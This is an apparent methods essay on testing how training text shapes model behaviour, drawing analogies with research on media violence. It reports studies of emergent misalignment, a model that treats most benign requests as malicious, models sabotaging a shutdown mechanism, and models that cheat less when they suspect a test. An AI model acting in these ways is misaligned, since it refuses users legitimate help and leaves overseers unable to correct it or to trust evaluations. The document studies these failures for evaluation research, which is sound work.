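*Is It Only the Violence?*, a much larger experiment, supports the same conclusion. Its 408 participants played a violent or non-violent game that was either easy or difficult. They won against another player, lost to one, or had no opponent. Only competition raised aggression. If about half of the participants played the violent game, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of violence of 0.3 standard deviations. Difficulty had no significant effect either, which is hard to reconcile with the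 Tetris results. Perhaps a difficult game is less frustrating than one that works against the player on every move.

Researchers who find an effect of violence had also tried to rule out competition as the cause. Craig Anderson, who helped develop the general aggression model, and Nicholas Carnagey used three versions of the car-racing game Carmageddon 2. One rewarded players for wrecking other cars, one penalised them for it, and one made it impossible. Players rewarded for wrecking cars were more aggressive afterwards. Adachi and Willoughby object that these players had two ways to compete, the race and the battle, while the others had only the race. Their objection is plausible, but nobody had asked the players how competitive each version felt. Anderson and Carnagey later matched violent and non-violent sports games on competitiveness, but players rated the violent game as harder and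 faster.

The cruder comparison can also be justified. If the violent games on sale are more competitive than other games, a parent deciding what to buy needs to know the effect of the whole game. The effect of violence alone matters to a legislator who wants to restrict violent games but not racing games.

### Harmless text can change behaviour too

The same choice exists for training data. Let m be the moral content of a text, where m₁ is bad and m₀ is harmless. Let c be everything else about it, such as topic, style, length and quality, where c₁ is typical of the text under study and c₀ of an ordinary corpus. Then

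E[Y(m₁, c₁)] − E[Y(m₀, c₀)] = {E[Y(m₁, c₁)] − E[Y(m₀, c₁)]} + {E[Y(m₀, c₁)] − E[Y(m₀, c₀)]}

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the bad content alone, because c is c₁ in both of its terms. The right-hand bracket is the effect of training on text that is just as unusual but harmless. Comparing the model with one trained on an ordinary corpus gives only the sum of these effects. Separating them requires a third model, trained on harmless text that resembles the text under study in every other way. This third model serves as a negative control, a condition that should show no effect if the experimenter's explanation is right.

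The right-hand bracket can be large enough to matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a small assistant with 8 billion parameters on harmless but odd material. One dataset contained 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other contained 200 ordinary questions with correct answers, all involving manure, stool samples and the like. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each, and used an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) to rate the answers for coherence and alignment.

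The model with unpopular tastes gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.88%), and the other model gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.52%). These rates are similar to the 4.01% that another research group found after training on deliberately bad code. The two studies may have differed in other ways, but a result of 4% or 5% can't be attributed to malicious training text without a baseline from a model trained on harmless text.

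A baseline of this size does not explain every case of emergent misalignment. When Gupta and colleagues used the same judge and scoring method on answers from a model the other group had trained on a legal dataset, 33% of the answers counted as misaligned. The exact rates depend on the judge and the cutoffs.

It is still unclear why harmless text has this effect. Gupta and colleagues list weaker safety training, lost ability and a change of persona as possible causes. Nearly a quarter of the answers from the model with unpopular tastes did not count as coherent, so some general damage seems likely. It would also help to know how often the same assistant gave misaligned answers before the extra training.

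Experiments that remove text also need a negative control. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) studied whether toxic text makes models more prone to stereotypes. They used small BERT-style models, which took roughly 30 GPU-hours to train from scratch on about 100 million words. A classifier labelled 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. To measure bias, they gave each model pairs of sentences or continuations, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it, and counted how often it preferred the stereotype. An unbiased model would score 50%.

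Deleting the toxic sentences lowered bias considerably and slightly reduced the model's grasp of grammar and basic facts. As a control, Trhlik and colleagues deleted an equal number of non-toxic sentences from another copy of the corpus. This caused the same loss of ability but a smaller fall in bias. They concluded that removing toxicity, rather than shrinking the corpus, was responsible for the lower bias.

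The control rules out corpus size as the full explanation, but not topic. Toxic sentences probably mention women, ethnic groups and religions more often than random sentences do, so deleting them also removes a lot of text about the groups in the test. A stricter control would delete polite sentences about the same groups.

Another experiment by Trhlik and colleagues gives some evidence for this concern. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own biases. But if hostile wording were the main cause, removing it should have reduced bias more. Stereotyped claims can survive a polite rewrite, and the smaller models may have learned bias from those claims.

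The right control depends on how the corpus was changed. To balance the corpus by gender, the same team copied every sentence with a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy, which made the corpus about 59% larger. For the control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. The control caused the same loss of ability as the gender swap but only a small reduction in bias, so most of the reduction in bias from the gender swap came from the balancing. They repeated the gender-swap run with four seeds and got similar results each time.

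### Four accounts of the same AI users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, went much further in holding everything but the content constant. They tested whether descriptions of the people who use AI change how a model treats people. From published reports on chatbot use, they compiled 1,625 scenarios, such as a researcher using an assistant to survey a field. They turned these into document plans that fixed the task, document type, outline and approximate length.

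A language model then wrote four versions of each document, which differed in what users mainly want. In the prosocial version, researchers use literature surveys to make findings accessible to others. In the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. A third version describes people advancing their own careers by fair means, and a fourth describes people who just want to finish the task. Each corpus had 12,358 training documents, and the average document length ranged from 863 to 896 words across the corpora. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an existing assistant, on each corpus, with three seeds per corpus. Differences between these models are very unlikely to come from topic, length or machine-written style.

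They tested trust with a game. The model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player can return some of it or keep everything. Sometimes the model also saw a record of the other player's past exchanges, and in some versions a random device decided how much came back. These are the average amounts sent after ten past exchanges:

| Who decides the return | Past returns | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
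|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The device is another kind of negative control. If the antisocial documents had made the model generally reluctant to send money, it would have sent little to the device too. Instead it sent less to people, and in the generous condition it was particularly wary of AI users, the group in the documents.

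The dollar amounts are not a very good measure of trust. Sending $7 to a device that usually returns little is a poor decision however much one trusts people. The prosocial model also sent a person nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, so more evidence of exploitation made it more generous.

The choice of baseline also matters. When the models had no record to go on, the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar person less than the prosocial model did, but more than the original Qwen did. An experimenter who had trained only the antisocial model and compared it with the original would have concluded that reading about exploitative users makes a model more trusting. Presumably, training on any documents of this kind changes how the model plays. The corpora about careers and finishing tasks could show how much, but Kumar and colleagues compared only the prosocial, antisocial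 and original models in the trust game. It is therefore unclear whether the antisocial documents lowered trust or the prosocial ones raised it, the same ambiguity that Bandura created by using a calm adult as the comparison.

A test of suspicion included all the models and had a clearer result. Each model judged the user's intent in requests written with a benign, ambiguous or malicious purpose. The antisocial model judged 78% of the benign requests to be malicious, while none of the others did so for more than 2%. Since the other three corpora came from the same scenarios, this is strong evidence that the antisocial motive in the documents caused the suspicion.

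The antisocial model also attributed bad intent to 99% of the ambiguous requests. For models trained on the other corpora, the rate was 26 to 29 percentage points higher when the user's five earlier requests had been exploitative than when they had been helpful to others, but the earlier requests made no difference for the antisocial model. Its general expectations about users seem to have outweighed the evidence about the individual user.

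The suspicious model gave more help with malicious requests than the original did, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.03 on a scale where higher means more help. One explanation is that documents about people who exploit others with AI usually also describe an AI that helps them, so the model may have learned about assistants as well as users. Matching could not remove this difference between the texts.

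Kumar and colleagues tested this by writing a new antisocial corpus that contained as little as possible about how the assistant behaves. The model still almost always agreed that users are exploitative and reported low trust in people. But when they trained only on these documents, the model sent a stranger $4.88 on average, compared with $3.51 for the original antisocial corpus. Descriptions of the assistant may therefore account for part of the effect on transfers.

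They also trained a model on text about misaligned AI, using documents that Tice and colleagues had released. It endorsed the antisocial claims about users only 7.8% of the time, so bad behaviour in the text was not enough to produce the belief. Its conduct was less distinct from the antisocial model's. In a fishing simulation, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to that limit, and the group succeeds if fish remain after 12 months. Groups of five untouched models always succeeded. When one antisocial model replaced an untouched one, all 15 groups failed. When the replacement was a model trained on misaligned-AI text, 5 of 15 groups succeeded. The antisocial model planned to mislead the others in every run, but the model trained on misaligned-AI text hardly ever did.

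When all five agents had trained on misaligned-AI text, every group ran out of fish, just as groups of five antisocial models did. But collapse is not a reliable sign of bad character, because groups of five prosocial models lasted the full year in only 6 of 15 runs. Training on documents had left the models prone to formatting errors in their answers. Kumar and colleagues gave them extra training to reduce these errors, but some remained. The difference between prosocial and antisocial groups is therefore more informative than the difference between either group and the untouched model.

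The documents might also have affected the model just by being unpleasant. As a further control, the team trained models on emotional accounts of good and bad luck in which nobody was at fault. When asked to describe users, these models portrayed them as manipulative in 4% of descriptions, compared with 36% for the antisocial model. The fishing simulation produced no meaningful results for these models, so it can't show whether unpleasant text alone damages cooperation.

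The main results also appeared in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an assistant from a different developer, but some details changed. OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training. The original OLMo sent $2.3, so here the antisocial documents did lower transfers. The result with the device was weaker. When past returns were exploitative, the antisocial OLMo sent more to the device ($3.5) than to a person ($1.5), but the prosocial OLMo sent the device even more ($6.5). The antisocial documents therefore seem to have made OLMo somewhat reluctant to send money in general, as well as distrustful of people.

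### Controls for the test itself

Even a perfectly matched corpus doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. An experimenter can check for this by running the test on harmless cases that resemble the target. Gupta and colleagues did this with two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity using simple classifiers. They had a model say false things without trying to fool anyone, by being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, or reciting an actor's line. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive. If such a probe gave a model trained on novels a higher score than one trained on news, the difference might mean only that the first model had learned to play characters.

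A positive control, a condition that should produce a large change if the test works, checks for the opposite problem, that the test can't detect a real effect. The hot sauce experiments contain one, although Adachi and Willoughby didn't design it as such. On its own, the lack of a difference between Conan and Fuel could mean that playing any game for 12 minutes has no effect on how people pour sauce. The large differences in their four-game experiment make that less likely.

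In 2021 the psychologist Joseph Hilgard proposed using positive controls to estimate the largest effect a measure of aggression could plausibly show. For a model, an experimenter could prompt it to distrust everyone, or train it directly on distrustful answers to similar questions. If even this hardly changes the model's distrust score, a null result for forum posts or novels is weak evidence that they have no effect. If the novels appear to have a larger effect than direct instruction, the experimenter should check for an error before reporting the result.

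The record of past exchanges is a natural positive control for the trust game. After reading about three exploitative exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial Qwen sent nothing, so the test can detect complete distrust. With no record, a model trained entirely on antisocial documents still sent $3.51. Training on millions of words about exploitative users made the model less trusting than training on prosocial documents did, but three lines about the other player had a much stronger effect.

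## Whether the test measures the disposition

Aggression researchers rarely see an assault, and researchers who study models rarely catch one deceiving its operators, so both rely on a proxy outcome, a convenient measure that stands in for the behaviour they want to study. What even a perfectly matched comparison can show is limited by the proxy's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure.

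### Noise blasts and hot sauce

Much of the argument about construct validity in media research concerned the Competitive Reaction Time Task, the most widely used behavioural test of aggression. The task grew out of a 1967 procedure in which participants gave each other electric shocks. Most modern versions use noise instead. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) provides one of these versions for other researchers to use.

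The participant sits at a computer and believes an opponent is playing remotely. Before each round, the participant sets the volume and duration of a noise for the opponent, using two sliders that run from 0 to 10. A rectangle on the screen then turns from yellow to red, and whoever clicks it first wins. The loser hears the noise the winner chose, which can reach 100 decibels and last five seconds.

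The opponent is not real, and a program fixes in advance who wins each round and what noise the participant hears. In the 30-round version, the opponent's noise is set to silent for the first six rounds, and then the participant loses the seventh and hears a fairly loud, long blast. Lobbestael and colleagues count the participant's settings up to that point as unprovoked aggression and the later ones as provoked aggression. Other researchers have scored the task in many different ways.

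Other laboratory tests give participants a mild way to hurt someone, such as taking points away from a competitor, sticking pins in a doll that represents a person, or, in Adachi and Willoughby's experiments, pouring hot sauce for a stranger who dislikes it. These tests are cheap and safe, and they record what people do rather than what they report about themselves.

Critics object that many versions of the noise task don't let participants choose silence. If the lowest setting is still a noise, a person who wants to hurt nobody gets a score above zero. Lobbestael and colleagues told participants that they could leave both sliders at zero, but before the analysis they excluded 17 of 620 participants for choosing 0 on every trial or 10 on every trial. A measure of aggression should include people who are never aggressive, though excluding such a small group can't have changed the results much.

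Another objection is that the experimenter appears to permit the harm. Someone in authority hands over the controls and explains that winners blast losers, so a participant may reasonably treat the noise as part of the game. Participants can also choose a loud setting for reasons other than wanting to cause harm. Lobbestael and colleagues told participants that the noise could affect the opponent's performance in the next round, which makes a loud blast a sensible way to win. Lobbestael and colleagues cite studies in which scores on the task were unrelated to competitiveness as a personality trait. Those studies are some evidence against a competitive motive, but they don't rule out that playing a competitive game makes people try harder to win the next one.

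The test is highly reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the rounds agree, ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across studies. But a habit of playing to win would also produce consistent scores, so reliability doesn't show that the test measures aggression. Better evidence is that scores rise when the opponent is provocative and when participants have drunk alcohol, and that they correlate with other laboratory tests and with people's reports of their recent aggressive acts.

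Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Lobbestael and colleagues recommend behavioural tests because people give flattering answers about themselves, but they validated their own scoring method against questionnaires on aggression and narcissism. They also cite, as evidence for the task, the finding that people choose louder noise after watching violent scenes. That finding can't support using the task in media research, where the effect of violent scenes is what's in dispute.

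The link to serious violence is the most doubtful part. *Examining the Validity of the Modified Taylor Competitive Reaction Time Test of Aggression* (Christopher Ferguson and Stephanie Rueda, 2009) found no meaningful relation between participants' noise settings and the violent acts they reported. But few young adults in such a sample have committed serious violence, so a study of this kind could easily miss a modest relation.

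Defenders of laboratory tests reply that a test doesn't have to resemble violence as long as the same causes affect both. Provocation, alcohol and anonymity make people more aggressive in the laboratory and outside it. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999), Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared the sizes of laboratory and field effects for 38 topics from across psychology and found a correlation of 0.73.

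This is good evidence that laboratory research in general isn't trivial. It is weaker evidence about any particular test, because a correlation across very different topics can be high even if some of the effects disappear or reverse in the field. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Gregory Mitchell, 2012) repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons. Laboratory and field results agreed most in industrial and organisational psychology. Effects from social psychology laboratories changed direction in the field most often, and small effects held up less well than large ones. Research on media violence mostly belongs to social psychology, and the effects it finds are small.

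### Violent films, games and recorded crime

The alternative is to measure crime. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared American assault records from 1995 to 2004 with cinema audiences for violent films. These audiences change sharply from one weekend to the next because of studios' release schedules, which have little to do with local crime. Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for factors such as the season, holidays and weather.

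For each additional million people who watched violent films, there were 1.1% to 1.3% fewer assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight, and the percentage drop was even larger in the six hours after midnight. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no change in crime over the following three weeks.

These results are compatible with an increase in aggression in the laboratory, because the two designs use different baselines. In the laboratory, the comparison group watches another film. Outside it, people who skip a violent film spend the evening however they otherwise would, which for some young men involves heavy drinking. The effect on crime therefore combines the effect of the film's content with the effect of spending two hours sober in a cinema. The content could make people somewhat more aggressive while the total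 number of assaults still falls.

The study is strong evidence that violent films don't cause a wave of assaults on the night people see them. It can't isolate the effect of the violence or detect a disposition that develops over years of viewing.

Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward (2016) took a similar approach in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, using weekly American sales of the 50 best-selling games from 2005 to 2008. Sales might rise for reasons that also affect crime, such as school holidays, so they used only the part of sales they could predict from a game's quality, other characteristics and time on the market. Higher sales of violent games did not lead to more violent crime, and may have led to slightly less.

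The estimate includes the effect of keeping players at home. Sales figures don't record who played a game or for how long. A rare effect on a few vulnerable players could be too small to detect in national totals, even if it mattered a great deal to their victims.

### What researchers observe when they test a model

Tests of models leave a similar gap between what researchers record and what they conclude:

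| Test | What researchers observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option scenarios | Which of two listed actions the model selects | What an AI system would do in that situation |
| Personality questionnaires | Whether the model endorses descriptions of itself | Traits such as impulsiveness |
| Toxicity classifiers | A program's score for the model's text | A tendency to insult or demean people |
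| LLM-judged answers | Another model's rating of free-form replies | Misalignment, deception or hostility |
| Simulated agent tasks | Commands, messages and files in an artificial environment | Conduct in real work |

Researchers often don't specify the inference from test result to disposition precisely enough to check it. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which four of nine safety benchmarks had no definition of what they were supposed to measure, and eight had no human results for comparison.

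Tice and colleagues say their scores on two-option scenarios measure how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. They acknowledge that the scores reflect propensities, not the ability to act on them. Their models were too small for long tasks with tools, so nobody could check whether a model that chose sabotage in a scenario would also attempt it. They had another language model, GPT-5.2, validate the questions, but this did not test whether the models' answers matched their behaviour.

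The format also lists the harmful action next to the harmless one, whereas a real system has to come up with a harmful action before it can take one. A model could pick the harmful action too often because it misreads the options, or avoid it because the wording reveals which option is harmful. The scores do allow precise comparisons between models, and two-option scenarios are one of the few tests that work on base models.

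Researchers have compared test answers with behaviour most directly for personality questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' reported traits did not reliably predict what they did in behavioural tasks. Instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. A training corpus could plausibly also change a model's answers without consistently changing its behaviour.

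In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made the two measures much more alike. They adapted 155 questionnaire statements so that each described what the model would recommend to a user. They then wrote 2,262 dilemmas from these statements, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that did not. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who read it preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

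The comparison with self-reports used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that no answer was obviously right. All 25 models' self-reports scored in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is striking but hard to interpret, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and whoever writes the dilemmas can make the impulsive action more or less attractive. The models' self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies. In a data ablation, one model can therefore report a nicer personality than another without giving different advice.

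Taubenfeld and colleagues let the models answer in their own words but required them to commit to one action. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the two actions. It agreed with the researchers in all 100 cases they checked, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The dilemmas still measure only advice. A model that tells a user to book the trip might be more careful if it had access to a bank account itself.

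**Toxicity classifiers.** A classifier trained on human ratings can score millions of outputs cheaply, and a higher average score usually means nastier text. But many classifiers react to topics and names of groups as well as to hostility, so their mistakes make up a larger share of high scores once most of the real hostility is gone. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a model's output and then asked people to rate it. After strong interventions, people often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained.

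Using the same classifier to select the training text and score the finished model can hide the classifier's errors. If it wrongly labels discussions of religion as toxic, the filter removes those discussions, the model writes less about religion, and the toxicity score falls. Human ratings of the outputs, or at least a classifier trained on different data, would expose the error.

**LLM-judged answers.** Free-form answers avoid the artificial choice between two options, but the score then depends on a judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same sets of answers with different judges and cutoff rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Using one judge for both models removes some of this variation from the comparison, as long as differences in writing style don't affect the judge's scores. Researchers can't assume this, because training on forum posts or novels changes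 a model's style.

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with human raters, but this can be misleading if the judge and the raters are answering the same faulty question. Gupta and colleagues examined a deception benchmark whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with people, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked information needed to determine the truth.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested how much a single misalignment rate reveals. The study trained eight models separately on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then scored the resulting 104 models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). It also scored them on the eight open-ended questions that researchers normally use. The misalignment rate from those questions had a correlation of 0.84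 with the average change across the eight behaviours.

So the usual rate is a decent measure of how much a model has changed, although some of the agreement may come from using the same judges for both tests. It is much worse at showing what has changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the usual questions but a clear increase in discrimination.

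A loss of ability can also look like misalignment. The model with the largest average change, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Another model lost almost as much but became only moderately misaligned, so lost ability probably doesn't explain the whole score, though it could explain part of it.

**Simulated agent tasks.** In these tasks the model acts, for example by running commands or sending messages, so researchers have less to infer about what it would do, but they still have to infer why. Gupta and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models sabotaged a mechanism that would shut them down, sometimes despite an instruction to allow it. The experimenters interpreted this as self-preservation. Later researchers traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Sabotage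 with these causes is still unsafe, but it doesn't show that a model wants to survive.

A simulation also has to resemble the work it stands for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in real use. Both settings involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so the test scores exaggerated how often the agents would make unsafe decisions in ordinary work, which is the opposite of what most people worry about.

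### When the model suspects a test

Participants try to work out what an experiment is about. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne argued that many of them then behave in the way they think will help the researcher. Someone who plays a violent game and then gets control of a noise machine can easily guess the hypothesis, and might choose louder noise to be helpful or quieter noise to look nice. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the violent game provides a clue that the other group doesn't get.

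Experimenters who use the noise task therefore try to convince participants that the opponent is real. Lobbestael and colleagues report that some show a fake connection screen, pretend to check on the opponent in another room, or make the participant wait while the opponent supposedly chooses a setting.

Evaluators of AI systems now need similar tricks, which often fail. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which leading models could distinguish tests from real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

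A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. It may also suspect a test without writing anything about it. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes behaviour in Mythos, an Anthropic model, that seemed to depend on recognising a test, although its written reasoning showed no sign of this. Monitors of AI agents typically read such reasoning along with the agents' actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

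Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested provide better evidence that the suspicion matters. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls tentative, in an environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). The size of the effect may not be typical, because peralice tested only one environment and picked the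 line that had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other trap environments, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task.

Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but stating an objective for the test moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed the objective incorrectly. These results may be consistent with peralice's, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Orne's participants similarly responded to what they thought the experimenter wanted to find.

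In a data ablation, this can create an effect where there is none. Let a be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, u its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't, and v its rate when it does. Then

Measured rate = (1 − a)u + av

If two models have the same u and v but suspect a test in different shares of cases, a₁ and a₀, their measured rates differ by (a₁ − a₀)(v − u). Suppose u is 34% and v is 7%, roughly as for Fable 5.2. If a model trained on one corpus suspects a test 80% of the time and a model trained on another does so 20% of the time, the first will appear 16 percentage points better behaved, although both would behave identically whenever they believed a situation was real.

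Text about AI is especially likely to cause this because some of it describes safety tests. Tice and colleagues note that discussions of monitoring could help a model infer when people are watching its reasoning. Their models were small and answered brief questions, so strategic behaviour probably doesn't explain their results. It would be a serious possibility if someone repeated the experiment with a much more capable model.

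### How to validate a proxy

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting, according to a stated scorer. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences in realistic use, such as leaving people with false beliefs, across different prompts and users. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. The cause might be a training signal, a feature of the prompt or something inside the model, and to identify it researchers have to intervene on it and test other explanations.

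A study can provide one kind of evidence without the others. A well-controlled data ablation provides causal evidence that a text changed a score, but usually no functional evidence. The same is true of most noise-blast experiments. Gupta and colleagues think that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring or further study, and that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use. They answer the objection that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco, by saying that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they don't describe it as settled.

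Suppose a developer wants to know whether training on advertising makes an assistant mislead customers, and uses two-option questions about sales conversations as a proxy. The developer should first define misleading as something observable, such as making a false statement that favours a sale when the correct information is in the conversation. This definition excludes honest mistakes and exaggeration in an advertisement that the customer asked for.

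To check the scoring next, people who don't know which model produced an answer should grade a sample, and a second judge should grade the rest with several cutoffs. The developer should include harmless cases that resemble deception, such as role-play, and measure ability and refusals separately. A model that has forgotten what the product does will make false statements even if it has no tendency to deceive.

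The developer should test the same behaviour in other formats, including open conversation and a simulated shop, and vary how obvious the test is. If the advertising model is worse only on two-option questions, the finding applies only to those questions. If the two models suspect a test at different rates, the developer needs more realistic cases before comparing them.

None of this shows that the proxy predicts what happens to customers. For that, the developer needs several pairs of models, trained on different texts, and a record of how often each one leaves real customers with a false belief. For each pair i, let ΔYᵢ be the difference in the proxy and ΔZᵢ the difference in the real outcome. Then fit

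ΔZᵢ = α + βΔYᵢ + εᵢ

If β is close to zero, changes in the proxy don't predict changes in the outcome. If α is not zero, training tends to change the outcome even when the proxy stays the same. The typical size of the error εᵢ shows how far off a prediction for a single new corpus could be. The pairs should include the kind of training the developer wants to study, because training on documents that resemble the test may change the proxy much more than the outcome.

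OpenAI has done something close to this for successive versions of its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 categories of bad behaviour whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold. A standard set of difficult prompts was right for 7 of the 13, which is close to chance.

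The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude method would produce a high correlation, because some kinds of bad behaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking that the method predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

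Most researchers can't run this check because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally have no access to users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried starting from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the predictions were weaker but still informative. A university group could at least use WildChat to test whether a change on its questionnaire carries over to the kinds of things people really ask.

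## How many trained models a finding rests on

A valid test can show precisely how one model behaves, but a claim about a corpus covers every model that someone could train on it. Those models can differ, because a new seed changes the starting parameters and usually the order of the documents. If a model trained on forum posts scores worse than one trained without them, the posts may be responsible, or that run may have turned out badly by chance.

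An experimenter assigns a corpus to a training run, not to a prompt, so the run is the unit of replication. The experimenter has to repeat it to find out how much of a result is chance. Putting a thousand prompts to one model is like watching one child for a thousand minutes after a violent film. The observer learns a lot about that child but very little about how another would react.

### Two games and a hundred players

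Media researchers mostly avoided this mistake, since they assigned films and games to dozens of people. But they made a similar one by using too few games. According to Johannes et al. (2022), the typical experiment has one group play a violent game and another a non-violent one, and results from such designs are unlikely to generalise. The comparison of Marathon 2 with Glider Pro 4, for example, had 99 participants but only two games. With enough players, an experiment like this can show that the two games have different effects, but not that violent games in general have different effects from non-violent ones, because any two games differ in many ways.

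The remedy is stimulus sampling, or using several examples of each category. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that an experiment with one example per category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part.

Their best illustration comes from research on child witnesses. Some experiments had found that mock jurors trust children less than adults, some that they trust children more, and some no difference. Most of these experiments had used a single child and a single adult reading the same script. In 1989 Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven mock jurors rate each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen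 adult, so experiments with one of each could easily contradict one another.

Methodologists disagree about how many stimuli an experiment needs. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends analysing stimuli as a sample from a larger population, and papers in this tradition call for using dozens or even hundreds. The research methods blog Data Colada replies that it matters more whether the stimuli have their effect for the hypothesised reason, and that this requires choosing them differently. The edited versions of Half-Life 2 fit this advice well. They can show whether violence matters in that game, but a claim about violent games in general still requires testing more games.

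A training run in a data ablation corresponds to a participant in a video game experiment, and the corpus corresponds to the game. Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether one particular corpus reliably has an effect. To find out whether novels or toxic forums in general have that effect, an experimenter needs several corpora of that kind.

### Separating runs from prompts

Suppose an experimenter trains n models on each of two corpora and puts m prompts to every model. Each group of n models is called an arm. Let σᵣ be the standard deviation of the models' true scores between runs on the same corpus, and σₚ the standard deviation of one model's scores from prompt to prompt. If every model gets its own random sample of prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two arms is

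SE = √[2(σᵣ² + σₚ²/m) / n]

More prompts shrink only the second term in the round brackets. More runs shrink both.

If σᵣ is 5 percentage points and σₚ is 50 points, its maximum for questions with two options, then one run per arm with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 7.4 points. An unlimited number of prompts would reduce it only to 7.1 points (5 × √2). Three runs per arm with 1,000 prompts each would reduce it to 4.3 points.

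All the models usually answer the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out of the comparison. But if the corpus affects some prompts more than others, the choice of prompts adds an error that more runs can't remove.

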